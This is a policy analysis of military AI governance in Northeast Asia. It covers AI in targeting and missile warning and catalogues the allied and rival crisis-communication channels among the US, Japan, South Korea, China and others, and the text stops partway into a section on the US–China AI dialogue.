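# Military AI governance in Northeast Asia: why it is divided by domain and forum, and what joining it up would require

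## Background: the states, their alliances and where AI enters military systems

Military AI governance in Northeast Asia consists of the rules, agreements and contacts through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence in their armed forces from causing an accident or a war. The seven governments involved are China, Japan, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Russia and the United States, which is outside the region but keeps forces in Japan and South Korea. Of the seven, only China, Russia, North Korea and the United States have nuclear weapons.

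These governments mostly handle military danger one domain at a time. A domain is a field of military activity with its own forces and officials, and the four that matter here are missiles, cyber, space and nuclear weapons. Each domain has its own channels, which are standing arrangements for governments to exchange data, consult or warn each other. Most channels link only two or three governments. AI is hard to govern this way because the software that now helps officers detect a missile or choose a target draws on several domains at once. A single fault can therefore be cross-domain, as when a cyber intrusion degrades missile warning.

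Umi Ariga (2026), a research fellow at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, argues in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, a paper for the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, that this mismatch is the region's central problem. Missile forces, satellites, cyber tools and AI increasingly share data and networks, so trouble in one can spread to the others, but the institutions that ought to contain it still work domain by domain. Ariga considers this interaction more dangerous than any single technology. Ariga does not think that AI overturns deterrence, and concedes a gap between what armies demonstrate and what they can do in battle. The paper therefore proposes a modest remedy, routine consultation among officials rather than an ambitious new treaty.

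### Who has promised to defend whom

The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and South Korea, but those two countries have no defence treaty with each other. If North Korea attacked one of them, the other would have no treaty obligation to fight.

| Governments | Instrument | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan | Treaty of 1960 | Both act against an armed attack on either in territory that Japan administers |
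| United States and South Korea | Treaty of 1953 | Each acts against an armed attack on the other's territory in the Pacific area |
| China and North Korea | Treaty of 1961 | Each gives immediate military help if the other comes under attack |
| Russia and North Korea | Treaty of 2024 | Each gives military help if the other comes under attack |
| China and Russia | Treaty of 2001 | Consultation in case of a threat, with no duty to fight |
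| United States and Taiwan | US law of 1979 | Washington supplies defensive arms, with no promise to fight |
| Japan and South Korea | None | Nothing |

No defense treaty covers Taiwan, but a war over it could easily reach the US bases in Japan, and an attack on those bases would immediately trigger the US–Japan treaty. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in November 2025 that Japan could intervene militarily in a conflict over Taiwan, and relations with Beijing deteriorated sharply afterwards, as Daily Sabah reported in *Japan looks to AI as it seeks record $55.6B defense budget*.

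The US treaties with Japan and South Korea both come with extended deterrence, the US promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. Both allies therefore depend on American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. South Korea is more closely tied to the United States than Japan is, because an American general would command the combined US and South Korean forces in wartime. Seoul hopes to take over that command in 2028.

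Allied channels connect two or all three of the United States, Japan and South Korea. Rival channels connect states that plan for conflict with each other, such as the United States and China.

### Where AI sits in military systems

Between a sensor and an order, AI now does four main jobs. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture. Image analysis finds vehicles, ships or launchers in photographs and video. Target selection turns those findings into a ranked list of things to strike. Decision-support systems rank, summarise or recommend options for a human commander. Early warning, the detection and reporting of a missile launch by satellites and radars, depends on sensor fusion as much as an air campaign does. (US officials have written "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI since autumn 2026. They mean the same software.)

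The American Maven system does all four jobs, and the public knows more about it than about any rival. It began in 2017 as a project to use machine learning to sort drone video. Palantir, a US data-analytics company, later turned it into a command-and-control platform that takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another function proposes which weapon to use against each target.

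US forces used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the software merged reports of enemy positions into a common picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and drafted a course of action with an attack route and a munition. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. In the first 38 days, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites.

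That last number matters for China and North Korea because a fast-growing list of command targets may include some that a government needs for its nuclear weapons. This risk arises where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, a condition known as entanglement.

Officially, officers review every target on the list before a strike order, but they may have little time for each one. The head of the US agency that then ran Maven said the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one US corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. These figures come from different settings, but if 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each would have a little over a minute per target.

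On the first day of the campaign, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare treats AI's role in the strike as unclear. Whatever the cause, the outdated map illustrates a risk with software that combines many sources into one picture. The software will include outdated entries, and the officer using it sees only the combined result.

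None of this has slowed adoption. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In a March letter, Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. He called for "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy", according to a Reuters report quoted in *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026). Every US combatant command already has the system, including the one responsible for the Pacific.

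China's army pursues the same ambition through its doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare, which means coordinated operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the minds of opponents, all relying on networked information systems and data fusion. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a study by three Georgetown University researchers of thousands of the army's procurement requests. The army is modernising in three overlapping phases, from mechanisation through networking to intelligent warfare, and is pushing hard into the last. It is testing AI for ship tracking, cyber defence, satellite warfare and decision support. Procurement requests show what the army wants, but they are weaker evidence of what its units have.

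In one reported trial of a decision aid, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology set a battalion-level system against five experienced officers in a simulated amphibious landing, the sort of operation a war over Taiwan would require. The system's main task was to point out what the commander did not yet know. The command team worked 43% faster with it, and under jamming the system recalled vital data with more than 90% accuracy, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian account of a South China Morning Post story. It did poorly with a commander whose past decisions it had no record of. The trial is limited evidence about a real landing because it was a simulation with only five officers.

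Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, examined what the Chinese army's own newspaper says about who makes the final decision. Articles that explicitly affirmed the commander's right to make it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, a Ukrainian summary of Lim's article. Over the same years, Xi Jinping's purges removed many of the experienced commanders on whom this principle relies. Lim is more worried about data. Officers who fear punishment may overstate their units' readiness, and AI will then make false reports look like verified assessments.

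South Korean units already use AI to analyse surveillance footage from the border with the North. The larger plans concern the "three-axis system" for countering North Korean missiles: the Kill Chain for striking launchers, a missile-defence network, and a plan for massive retaliation. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, lists AI's planned roles in each. In the Kill Chain, it would identify and track targets and speed up the decision to strike. In missile defence, it would fuse sensor data, predict trajectories, allocate interceptors and reduce false alarms. The retaliation plan would have its own decision-support system. Fewer false alarms would make the peninsula safer, but a faster Kill Chain might not if leaders in Pyongyang came to fear losing their arsenal before they could use it.

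AI is also entering the system that American and South Korean officers use to command joint operations on the peninsula. An upgrade will add automated situation analysis and decision support, and the South Korean military wants it working by 2029, a year after the target date for South Korea to take over wartime command. The defence ministry opened the first of five AI research hubs in October 2026. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (The Korea Times, 2026) described a planned hub in Seoul that will use classified data for command and control, and another for automated target recognition. The army has also commissioned a study for a platform that would handle satellite images from collection through to damage assessment (The Korea Herald, *South Korean military eyes AI-powered platform to integrate satellite, geospatial data*).

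Japan started later. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) judged its progress "modest and incremental" as of March 2026, with more guidelines than working systems. The Iran war seems to have sped up this progress. *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the defence ministry had studied the campaign and concluded that Japan's forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making.

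*令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), the Japanese Ministry of Defense's outline of its budget request for fiscal 2027, includes a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that directs the three services together. The system would integrate data, help select targets and display the state of the battle. The request also includes an "AI orchestrator", a platform that would send each task to a suitable model according to the task's difficulty and secrecy, and a prototype satellite whose onboard AI would combine data from other satellites and exchange it with weapons such as long-range missiles. None of the three items has a price yet, because the government is revising its main security documents first.

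Japan has not decided whose software to use in its military command system. *Japan considering US firm Palantir for army command-and-control* (Gökce, 2026) cites an Asahi Shimbun report that defence officials were evaluating Maven, while others in the government and ruling coalition worried about depending on a foreign supplier. By August the government was considering a system with Japanese AI at its core and a link to American AI (Jiji Press, *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System*). Shared software would give Japan and the United States a more similar picture of a crisis, but it could also lead both to make the same errors.

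### Three things that "governance" can mean

Military AI governance can mean rules on how armed forces use AI. *Military AI Governance in East Asia* (Teeratanabodee, 2022) used the term in this sense, for "a system of rules, standards, and practices" to guide the making and use of AI. It found that such efforts in China, Japan and South Korea were largely limited to civilian uses. That has since changed. Japan's Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026 says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*, in The Straits Times, noted that this wording is stronger than in the policy it replaced. In South Korea, 33 lawmakers from both main parties proposed a military AI law in February 2026. The Korea Herald's *Bipartisan military AI bill proposed at National Assembly* reported that the law would require human intervention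 wherever automated decisions could seriously endanger life.

Others mean cooperation in building and sharing systems, such as Japan's possible purchase of Maven and the joint American and South Korean command system. Ariga's survey of existing frameworks includes a Korean-American contract to develop drones, a UN resolution on military AI and the sharing of missile-warning data, though these have little in common as tools for preventing a war.

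The remaining meaning is crisis management, which covers what officials do when an AI-assisted system raises an alarm, breaks down or comes under attack and neither side is sure what has happened. The tools for this predate AI and include confidence-building measures and incident channels. A confidence-building measure is a usually non-binding step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading an opponent. An incident channel is used to report a specific accident or disruption while it is still going on. Choi wants crisis communications of this kind among Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang, "to whatever extent possible".

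Crisis management is the main subject here because progress on the other two does not provide it. A Japanese officer can follow every principle in the new vision and still not know whether a satellite that has gone silent has failed or been jammed by an enemy. Sharing the American software would help that officer compare information with Washington, but Beijing may have the information needed to explain what happened.

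## List the allied channels for missiles, cyber, space and nuclear deterrence

The United States, Japan and South Korea would use their allied channels to compare information if a warning system malfunctioned. The three militaries exchange data on North Korean missile launches automatically and around the clock, but on cyber attacks, satellites and nuclear weapons, their officials mostly hold meetings. Taiwan takes part in none of these channels.

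### Missiles: two agreements on sharing secrets

Japan and South Korea can pass each other military secrets in two ways, one through Washington and one direct.

The route through Washington dates from December 2014, when deputy heads of the South Korean, Japanese and U.S. defence ministries signed the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement*. Japan's ministry gives a classified report to the Pentagon, which marks it with the equivalent American classification and forwards it to Seoul. South Korean reports reach Tokyo the same way. The Pentagon can do this because the United States already had secrecy agreements with South Korea (from 1987) and Japan (from 2007), which still govern how each ally's secrets are handled.

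The arrangement is not legally binding, and any of the three parties can leave after giving written notice. It covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, which excludes Chinese missiles and any satellite failure that nobody can connect to North Korea.

Japan and South Korea can share military secrets directly under GSOMIA, a binding agreement they signed in Seoul on 23 November 2016. The *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, protects defence-related secrets in any domain, so a Japanese officer could lawfully use it to send Seoul classified evidence of a jammed satellite or a cyber intrusion. It renews automatically every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice to end it, as Seoul did in 2019 before changing course.

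Officials have made little use of this freedom. Sakata (2024), in *Camp David and US-Japan-ROK Trilateral Security and Defense Cooperation*, called the agreement underused. A Yomiuri Shimbun report, republished by Asia News Network as *Japan, South Korea eye radar link with US* (2023), noted that Japan and South Korea exchanged information under it only after incidents.

The agreement's security rules range from double sealed envelopes for paper to encryption and security accreditation for computer systems. Several of its terms would constrain AI. The receiving country may use a secret only for the purpose for which the sender provided it. It also needs the sender's written approval to release the secret to a firm from a third country. If Japan bought Palantir's Maven, it would probably need Seoul's approval before putting South Korean secrets where the company's staff could read them. Training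 a model on those secrets might count as a new purpose, which would also need approval.

One article of the agreement comes close to creating a channel for reporting incidents. A government that loses the other's secrets, or suspects that someone has compromised them, must tell the other immediately, investigate, and report what it finds. A hacker who copied South Korean files from a Japanese network would trigger this duty. It is less clear whether a hacker who altered the files or blocked access to them would, because the agreement does not define "compromise". The duty also applies only to secrets exchanged under this agreement, whereas the launch-warning link that the two governments now use every day was planned around the 2014 arrangement.

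### How a launch warning travels

Until December 2023, missile warnings moved along two separate chains that met only on the American side. Yang's *South Korea, US, and Japan to Share North Korean Missile Information* describes one chain running from the South Korean military through US Forces Korea to the wider US military, and the other from Japan's Self-Defense Forces through US Forces Japan.

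South Korea and the United States each had a missile operations cell, and the two cells already exchanged data in real time. According to Yang's *The Key to Korea-US-Japan Intelligence Exchange is 'Real-Time'*, the South Korean cell drew on the country's radars and destroyers, while the American cell also had satellites and high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. Japan had its own real-time link with US forces. American officers could therefore see data from both allies, but South Korea and Japan could not routinely see each other's.

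The United States, South Korea and Japan shared data directly during exercises. *U.S., Republic of Korea, and Japan Participate in Missile Defense Exercise* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2022) describes how their navies practised tracking a ballistic missile off Hawaii in August 2022 and exchanged data under a three-way agreement.

A false alarm in April 2023 showed why Japan could use South Korean radar data. North Korea launched a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, and Japanese radar data made part of it look like a second missile. The government wrongly predicted an impact near Hokkaido and issued a public alert through J-Alert, the national warning system. The software had misread a real missile or received too little data from the sensors; there was no enemy interference. South Korean radars are much closer to the launch sites, and Asia News Network reported that their data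 should make such predictions more accurate.

The three leaders had promised in November 2022 to share warning data in real time. On 19 December 2023 their defence ministers announced that the system was fully active, in a statement published as Japan's Ministry of Defense's *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023). A warning now takes roughly this route:

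1. An American satellite detects the heat of the rocket, and South Korean radars usually detect the missile within 30 seconds to a minute of launch.
2. The South Korean data goes to the operations centre for the country's air and missile defences, and then through a connecting centre to US Forces Korea.
3. US Forces Korea sends it to a control centre at US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii.
4. Hawaii sends it to the command systems of US Forces Japan and the Self-Defense Forces. Data from Japan travels to Hawaii and on to South Korea.
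5. All three militaries can follow the missile's path and see its expected point of impact while it is still in the air.

Japan and South Korea are not allied with each other, which made it difficult to connect their systems directly, so the "three-way" link runs through an American headquarters in Hawaii. Indo-Pacific Command led the project, according to Defense One (2023).

Shin Won-sik, then South Korea's defence minister, said that the three had previously shared data only during exercises, and mainly from sensors at sea. They now share it every hour of the year and include sensors on land. Yang, in *What is the Source of Shared Information*, listed the main ones:

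| Sensor | Operator | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites | United States | Heat of the launch; help when a manoeuvring missile drops off radar |
| Green Pine land radars, range over 600 km | South Korea | Early tracking, especially of short-range missiles |
| Radar of the THAAD missile-defence battery, range over 800 km | US forces in South Korea | A second early track from land |
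| Radars on Aegis air-defence destroyers | All three navies | Tracking from positions at sea |
| Radars at Shariki and Kyogamisaki in Japan, range about 2,000 km | US forces in Japan | Later flight, especially towards the north-east |
| Four long-range land radars, range over 1,000 km | Japan | Later flight and descent |

(Yang credits the Shariki and Kyogamisaki radars to Japan, but American troops run both.)

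Neither ally's radars are enough alone, because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles from distant radars. A sea-level radar about 900 km from a launch site, roughly the distance from Kyogamisaki to Pyongyang, cannot detect a missile until it has climbed to around 50 km. A radar 200 km away can detect it at about 2 km. South Korean radars therefore detect the ascent first, while Japanese radars are better placed to observe the descent of a missile that flies east. *Japan, U.S. and South Korea to share missile-warning data from next month* (Dominguez, 2023) quotes the defence analyst Masashi Murano as saying that radars in Japan cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

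Satellites do not have this problem, but neither ally has its own infrared warning satellites. Both relied on radars and on data that the United States chose to share (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Better connections between the radars have not ended that dependence.

AI is entering this network through an upgrade to the command system that American and South Korean officers share. Kim reported in *Japan-South Korea Technology Cooperation Reinforces Trilateral Missile-Tracking Network With U.S.* that the upgrade will include analysis of satellite images for signs that mobile launchers are preparing to fire. This would give commanders a judgement of North Korea's intentions before there is any missile to track, but such a judgement is much easier to get wrong than a radar track. The three governments have not announced whether they will share these AI assessments over the warning link.

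The statement that activated the link has no provision for AI, or for one military to warn the others that its own data may be wrong. Military operators may well have a procedure for such warnings, but they have not published one. This would be the most useful thing to ask about in any review of the link, because a bad track can now reach three command systems at once.

Diplomats have a separate, much slower channel. Senior diplomats from the three countries consulted by telephone the day after North Korea fired a barrage of short-range missiles on 20 August 2026. They use this channel whenever North Korea launches a ballistic missile, according to South Korea's foreign ministry, cited in the Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan share information, discuss response to NK missile launch* (2026). The American on the call, David Wilezol, a deputy assistant secretary of state (Korea Times, *S. Korea,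 US, Japan hold talks on N. Korea*, 2026), also attended a meeting of the three countries' North Korea officials in Tokyo on 12 June. These officials know each other and can talk at short notice, which is valuable in a crisis that lasts days, but most missiles in the region land within minutes.

### Cyber: a channel built around North Korean theft

The three-way cyber channel also began in 2023. At Camp David in August, the three leaders agreed to set up a working group on North Korean cyber activity. Dominguez reported that their governments agreed in early November to add high-level consultations. Senior diplomats held the working group's first meeting in Tokyo that December.

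The allied cyber channel deals mostly with North Korea's use of stolen cryptocurrency and the wages of disguised IT workers to pay for weapons. The United States, Japan and South Korea compare evidence about who was responsible for thefts, warn companies and coordinate sanctions. In January 2025, they jointly blamed North Korea for several thefts, including the theft of about $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in May 2024.

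That pace is reasonable for sanctions, but a commander with a suspicious radar picture may have only a few minutes. The group's remit is also a problem, because a cyber incident would clearly fall within it only once officials suspected North Korea. In the first hour of a serious intrusion, they may have no idea who is responsible.

The subject still has political support. The three foreign ministers discussed North Korea's "illicit cyber activities" in Ankara in July 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US, Japan reaffirm denuclearization on peninsula, deepen energy cooperation*.

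Washington's bilateral cyber channels with Japan and South Korea are broader. The United States and Japan have held a regular cyber dialogue since 2013, led by their foreign ministries, and they agreed in 2019 that a cyber attack could in some cases trigger their defence treaty. The American and South Korean presidents adopted a cybersecurity framework in April 2023 that covers information sharing and joint responses and is not confined to North Korea. If a military network in Japan or South Korea were hacked, its government would therefore most naturally tell Washington first, and Washington would then have to decide whether to tell the other ally.

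### Space: talks about policy, with some tracking data

Mid-level policy directors from the three governments held a dialogue on space security in November 2023. According to Ariga, it covered threats, national strategies and responsible behaviour in orbit. Discussing these topics can help officials agree on what counts as hostile behaviour, but it doesn't give them a way to report that a satellite has just gone silent.

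Most of the practical cooperation is bilateral. The United States has held a broad space dialogue with Japan since 2013 and a space policy dialogue with South Korea since 2015. It also agreed to share tracking data on satellites and debris with Japan in 2013 and with South Korea in 2014. This data can help rule out a collision when a satellite fails. It is less useful for identifying jamming or a cyber intrusion, because either can happen without changing the satellite's orbit.

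In January 2023, Washington and Tokyo declared that an attack in space could trigger their defence treaty. They would then have to decide, perhaps quickly, whether a satellite failure was an attack, and they could do this together. South Korea depends on the same American warning satellites, but there is no standing three-way incident channel through which it could take part.

### Nuclear deterrence: two separate conversations with Washington

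The United States, Japan and South Korea have no three-way channel for nuclear weapons. The United States discusses extended deterrence with each ally separately, and neither ally attends the other's meetings.

The US–Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue began in 2010. It met most recently in Tokyo on 8 and 9 June 2026, where the foreign and defence ministries of both countries chaired it jointly. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026) lists the military bodies present, including US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, and Indo-Pacific Command. Indo-Pacific Command also runs the hub for missile warnings, so it already connects missile warning with nuclear deterrence, although the two have separate channels.

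The dialogue exists mainly to let Japanese officials understand and influence American nuclear policy in peacetime. In December 2024, the two governments completed guidelines that also cover how they would communicate about deterrence in a crisis, but the text is secret.

The US–South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group is newer and closer to military planning. The two presidents created it in April 2023, and senior defence officials now lead it. The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before any use of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula, and to maintain the communications needed to do so. Guidelines from July 2024 cover consultation in a crisis and planning for South Korean conventional forces to support an American nuclear operation. The group held its fifth meeting in December 2025.

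South Korea therefore has a clearer promise of consultation than Japan, at least in public. But the promise covers the use of nuclear weapons, and trouble might start much earlier. If a corrupted warning led American commanders to raise their readiness, the published terms do not make clear that the United States would tell either ally why, or give both the same explanation.

### What already spans the domains

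The Commitment to Consult, a two-paragraph pledge from the Camp David summit, is the broadest of the few arrangements with a wider remit. The three leaders promised to consult quickly about any regional challenge or threat that affects their shared interests, share information and coordinate their response. Sakata notes that the pledge goes beyond North Korea and could include a crisis over Taiwan. It would also cover an AI failure or a cyber intrusion that disrupted missile warning. It is a political promise with no legal force, and it does not specify who calls whom, how soon, or with what information.

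The Trilateral Security Cooperation Framework adds regular meetings. The three defence ministers signed the memorandum, which is not legally binding, in Tokyo on 28 July 2024, and it took effect the same day. It covers senior policy talks, information sharing, exercises and defence exchanges, according to the *Japan-United States-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2024). The Japan Times described it as an attempt to make cooperation harder to reverse, a few months before a new American president took office.

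Under the framework, ministers, military chiefs and senior policy officials are supposed to meet regularly and take turns as hosts. The military chiefs have done so. They held their 23rd meeting in Washington on 15 July 2026, as recorded in the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Republic of Korea-United States-Japan Trilateral Chiefs of Defense Joint Press Statement* (2026), and plan to meet in Japan in 2027. They also recognised a need for deeper cooperation "across multiple domains", according to The Korea Herald. The Japanese and South Korean chiefs separately agreed to improve communication and intelligence sharing between their staffs.

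Ministers have done less. In 2024 they agreed to hold their next full meeting in South Korea in 2025. The three gathered on the sidelines of larger conferences in Malaysia in November 2025 and in Singapore in May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea, U.S., and Japan Defense Chiefs Meet in Singapore* reported that in Singapore they talked informally and took a photograph but had no time for an official meeting. A new arrangement should probably not wait for a ministerial meeting.

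The level below them is more promising. The Defense Trilateral Talks bring together senior policy officials, supported by a working group of directors. That group met in Seoul in April 2025 and held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Japan-U.S.-Republic of Korea Defense Trilateral Talks Working Group meeting and TTX*, 2025). Directors can speak for their offices, and they are junior enough to know how the systems work. They could add a corrupted warning feed to their next exercise without a new agreement.

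The three governments also opened a secretariat in November 2024, inside South Korea's foreign ministry in Seoul, to coordinate their joint security, economic and technology projects and check that each government keeps its promises. Ariga counts it among the foundations for future work on emerging technology. Its staff could keep a list of contacts, circulate papers and record what officials agreed after an incident. They have no mandate to run a crisis and no part in the military warning link, so the secretariat could handle a live incident only if the governments changed its role.

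The broadest bilateral channel for an emergency is probably the Alliance Coordination Mechanism, which the United States and Japan set up in 2015. It links their foreign and defence ministries with their military headquarters in peacetime and in war, and its remit includes space and cyberspace. The closest equivalent in the US–South Korea alliance is the combined military command. Policy officials from those two countries also meet in the Korea–US Integrated Defense Dialogue, which reviews the alliance as a whole and held its 28th session in Washington on 12 and 13 May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement for the 28th Korea-U.S. Integrated Defense Dialogue* (2026). Each alliance can therefore deal with several domains at once, but Japan and South Korea have no similar channel with each other.

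They have, however, begun to talk about AI. The Asia Business Daily reported that their defence ministers agreed in Seoul on 8 September 2025 to strengthen cooperation in advanced technology, including AI, unmanned systems and space, during the first visit by a Japanese defence minister in ten years. The two governments renewed the commitment in 2026 under Japan's new leadership. Vice-ministers discussed AI and unmanned systems again in Tokyo in October, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm cooperation* (2026).

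In these announcements, the two governments promise cooperation and exchanges but do not name a shared system or a budget. They may find it easier to start with research than with sharing secrets. Even so, AI has a clearer place here than on any other allied defence agenda, though the focus is on what to develop. The three foreign ministers likewise discussed AI in Ankara as a matter of economic security, alongside quantum technology and nuclear energy. The officials who would have to explain a strange alarm work in other channels, whose published terms do not mention AI.

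The table compares the channels. A body marked "None confirmed" may still be active, since governments do not announce every working-level meeting.

| Channel, parties and start | Level | What passes | Use in an emergency | AI on the agenda | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing arrangement: all three, 2014 | Defence ministries | Secrets about North Korean nuclear and missile threats | Yes, through the Pentagon | No | Standing arrangement |
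| GSOMIA: Japan and South Korea, 2016 | Defence officials | Any military secret | Allowed, but little used | No | Standing agreement |
| Launch-warning link: all three, December 2023 | Military operators | Flight path and expected impact point | Yes, at all hours | Not in its founding statement | Tested in September |
| Diplomats' consultations on launches: all three | Senior diplomats | Assessments and planned responses | Yes, by telephone | No | Call in August |
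| Cyber working group: all three, 2023 | Senior diplomats | Evidence and warnings about North Korean hacking | No published procedure | Not in its remit | None confirmed |
| Cyber dialogue: US and Japan, 2013 | Foreign ministries and other agencies | Policy and threat information | Mainly through other alliance channels | Not in its remit | None confirmed |
| Cyber framework: US and South Korea, 2023 | Presidents adopted it; agencies carry it out | Threat information and response plans | Yes, in principle | Not in its remit | None confirmed |
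| Space security dialogue: all three, November 2023 | Directors | Views on threats, strategy and behaviour in orbit | No published procedure | Not among its listed subjects | None confirmed |
| Space talks and tracking data: US with Japan, 2013; US with South Korea, 2014–15 | Policy officials and military operators | Policy; positions of satellites and debris | Tracking data can help | Not in their remit | None confirmed |
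| Extended Deterrence Dialogue: US and Japan, 2010 | Senior officials and military commands | Nuclear policy and planning | Secret guidelines cover communication | Not in its remit | Met in June |
| Nuclear Consultative Group: US and South Korea, 2023 | Senior defence officials | Nuclear planning and consultation | Yes, on possible nuclear use | Not in its remit | None confirmed |
| Commitment to Consult: all three, 2023 | Leaders and governments | Information and plans on any shared threat | Yes, but with no set procedure | Broad enough to include it | Standing pledge |
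| Security Cooperation Framework: all three, 2024 | Ministers, military chiefs and policy officials | Policy, warning data and exercise plans | Through the warning link | Not among its four areas | Chiefs met in July |
| Secretariat: all three, 2024 | Diplomats | Follow-up on joint projects | No | Through technology projects | None confirmed |
| Alliance Coordination Mechanism: US and Japan, 2015 | Ministries and military headquarters | Operational and policy information | Yes | Not in its remit | Standing mechanism |
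| Integrated Defense Dialogue: US and South Korea, 2011 | Senior defence officials | Policy across the alliance | Mainly through the combined command | Not in its remit | Met in May |
| Technology cooperation: Japan and South Korea, 2025 | Ministers and vice-ministers | Plans for cooperation and exchanges | No | Yes | Vice-ministers met in October |

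## List the channels between rivals

Most of the channels between rivals in Northeast Asia deal with ships and aircraft that come too close to each other. If an American warning system showed a missile that no Japanese or South Korean radar could find, the three allies could compare data within minutes, but they would still want to know whether anyone had launched one. Washington has an agreed way to ask Moscow, but not Beijing or Pyongyang.

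### The United States and China at sea and in the air

The oldest regular channel between the American and Chinese militaries is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which their defence ministers signed in January 1998. Officers meet under it to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The meetings are scheduled in advance, so the agreement is little help on the day of an accident. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September.

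In November 2014 the two governments added rules for encounters at sea, and a 2015 annex extended them to encounters in the air. Under these rules, crews should make radio contact early, keep a safe distance, and avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars at each other. A companion memorandum from 2014 encourages each military to tell the other about major activities such as new defence policies and large exercises. Washington pressed for an annex on ballistic missile launches, which would have put missiles and ships in the same framework, but the two sides never agreed on one.

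Both militaries still use the maritime channel. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how the encounter rules had worked over the year and chose topics for 2027.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat the agreement as a model for talks on AI. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something useful from attending. That seems right, but a narrow scope leaves out other domains. An officer in Shanghai could complain about a reckless interception, but would have had little reason to bring a satellite specialist.

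### Crisis calls between the two militaries

The two defence ministries have had a dedicated telephone line for emergencies since 2008, and a 2015 annex to the notification memorandum sets out how to use it in a crisis. The line works only if the other side answers, and China has refused or cut off military contact during political disputes.

Defence officials discuss how to handle such emergencies in the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which first met by video in October 2020. Its fourth meeting was in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, although some news reports called it the first. According to Global Times, the officials discussed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, strengthening communication and avoiding miscalculation. That summary is too general to show whether they covered AI, satellites or missile warning.

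China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, that the two presidents had agreed their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Hong Kong press reports, noted that the Chinese announcement did not specify the contents. The memorandum might create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing lines, or define which events call for consultation. The White House's list of summit results did not include it, and by 27 September neither the Pentagon nor US Indo-Pacific Command had publicly confirmed it. Neither government has announced a signing since.

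An unsigned memorandum can still be changed. Adding one clause to let either military use the existing telephone line to report interference with satellites or warning systems would extend the memorandum's scope beyond ships and aircraft.

Senior commanders have also begun talking again. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, met Yang Zhibin, the head of China's Eastern Theater Command, in Canada in late August. Their first meeting ended a two-year gap in contact at that level. Yang's forces face Taiwan and Japan, and Paparo's headquarters runs the hub of the allied missile-warning link. They would have good reason to speak during a false alarm, but no published procedure provides for it.

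### The AI dialogue and its incident channel

AI has its own channel between Washington and Beijing, led by the officials in charge of trade talks.

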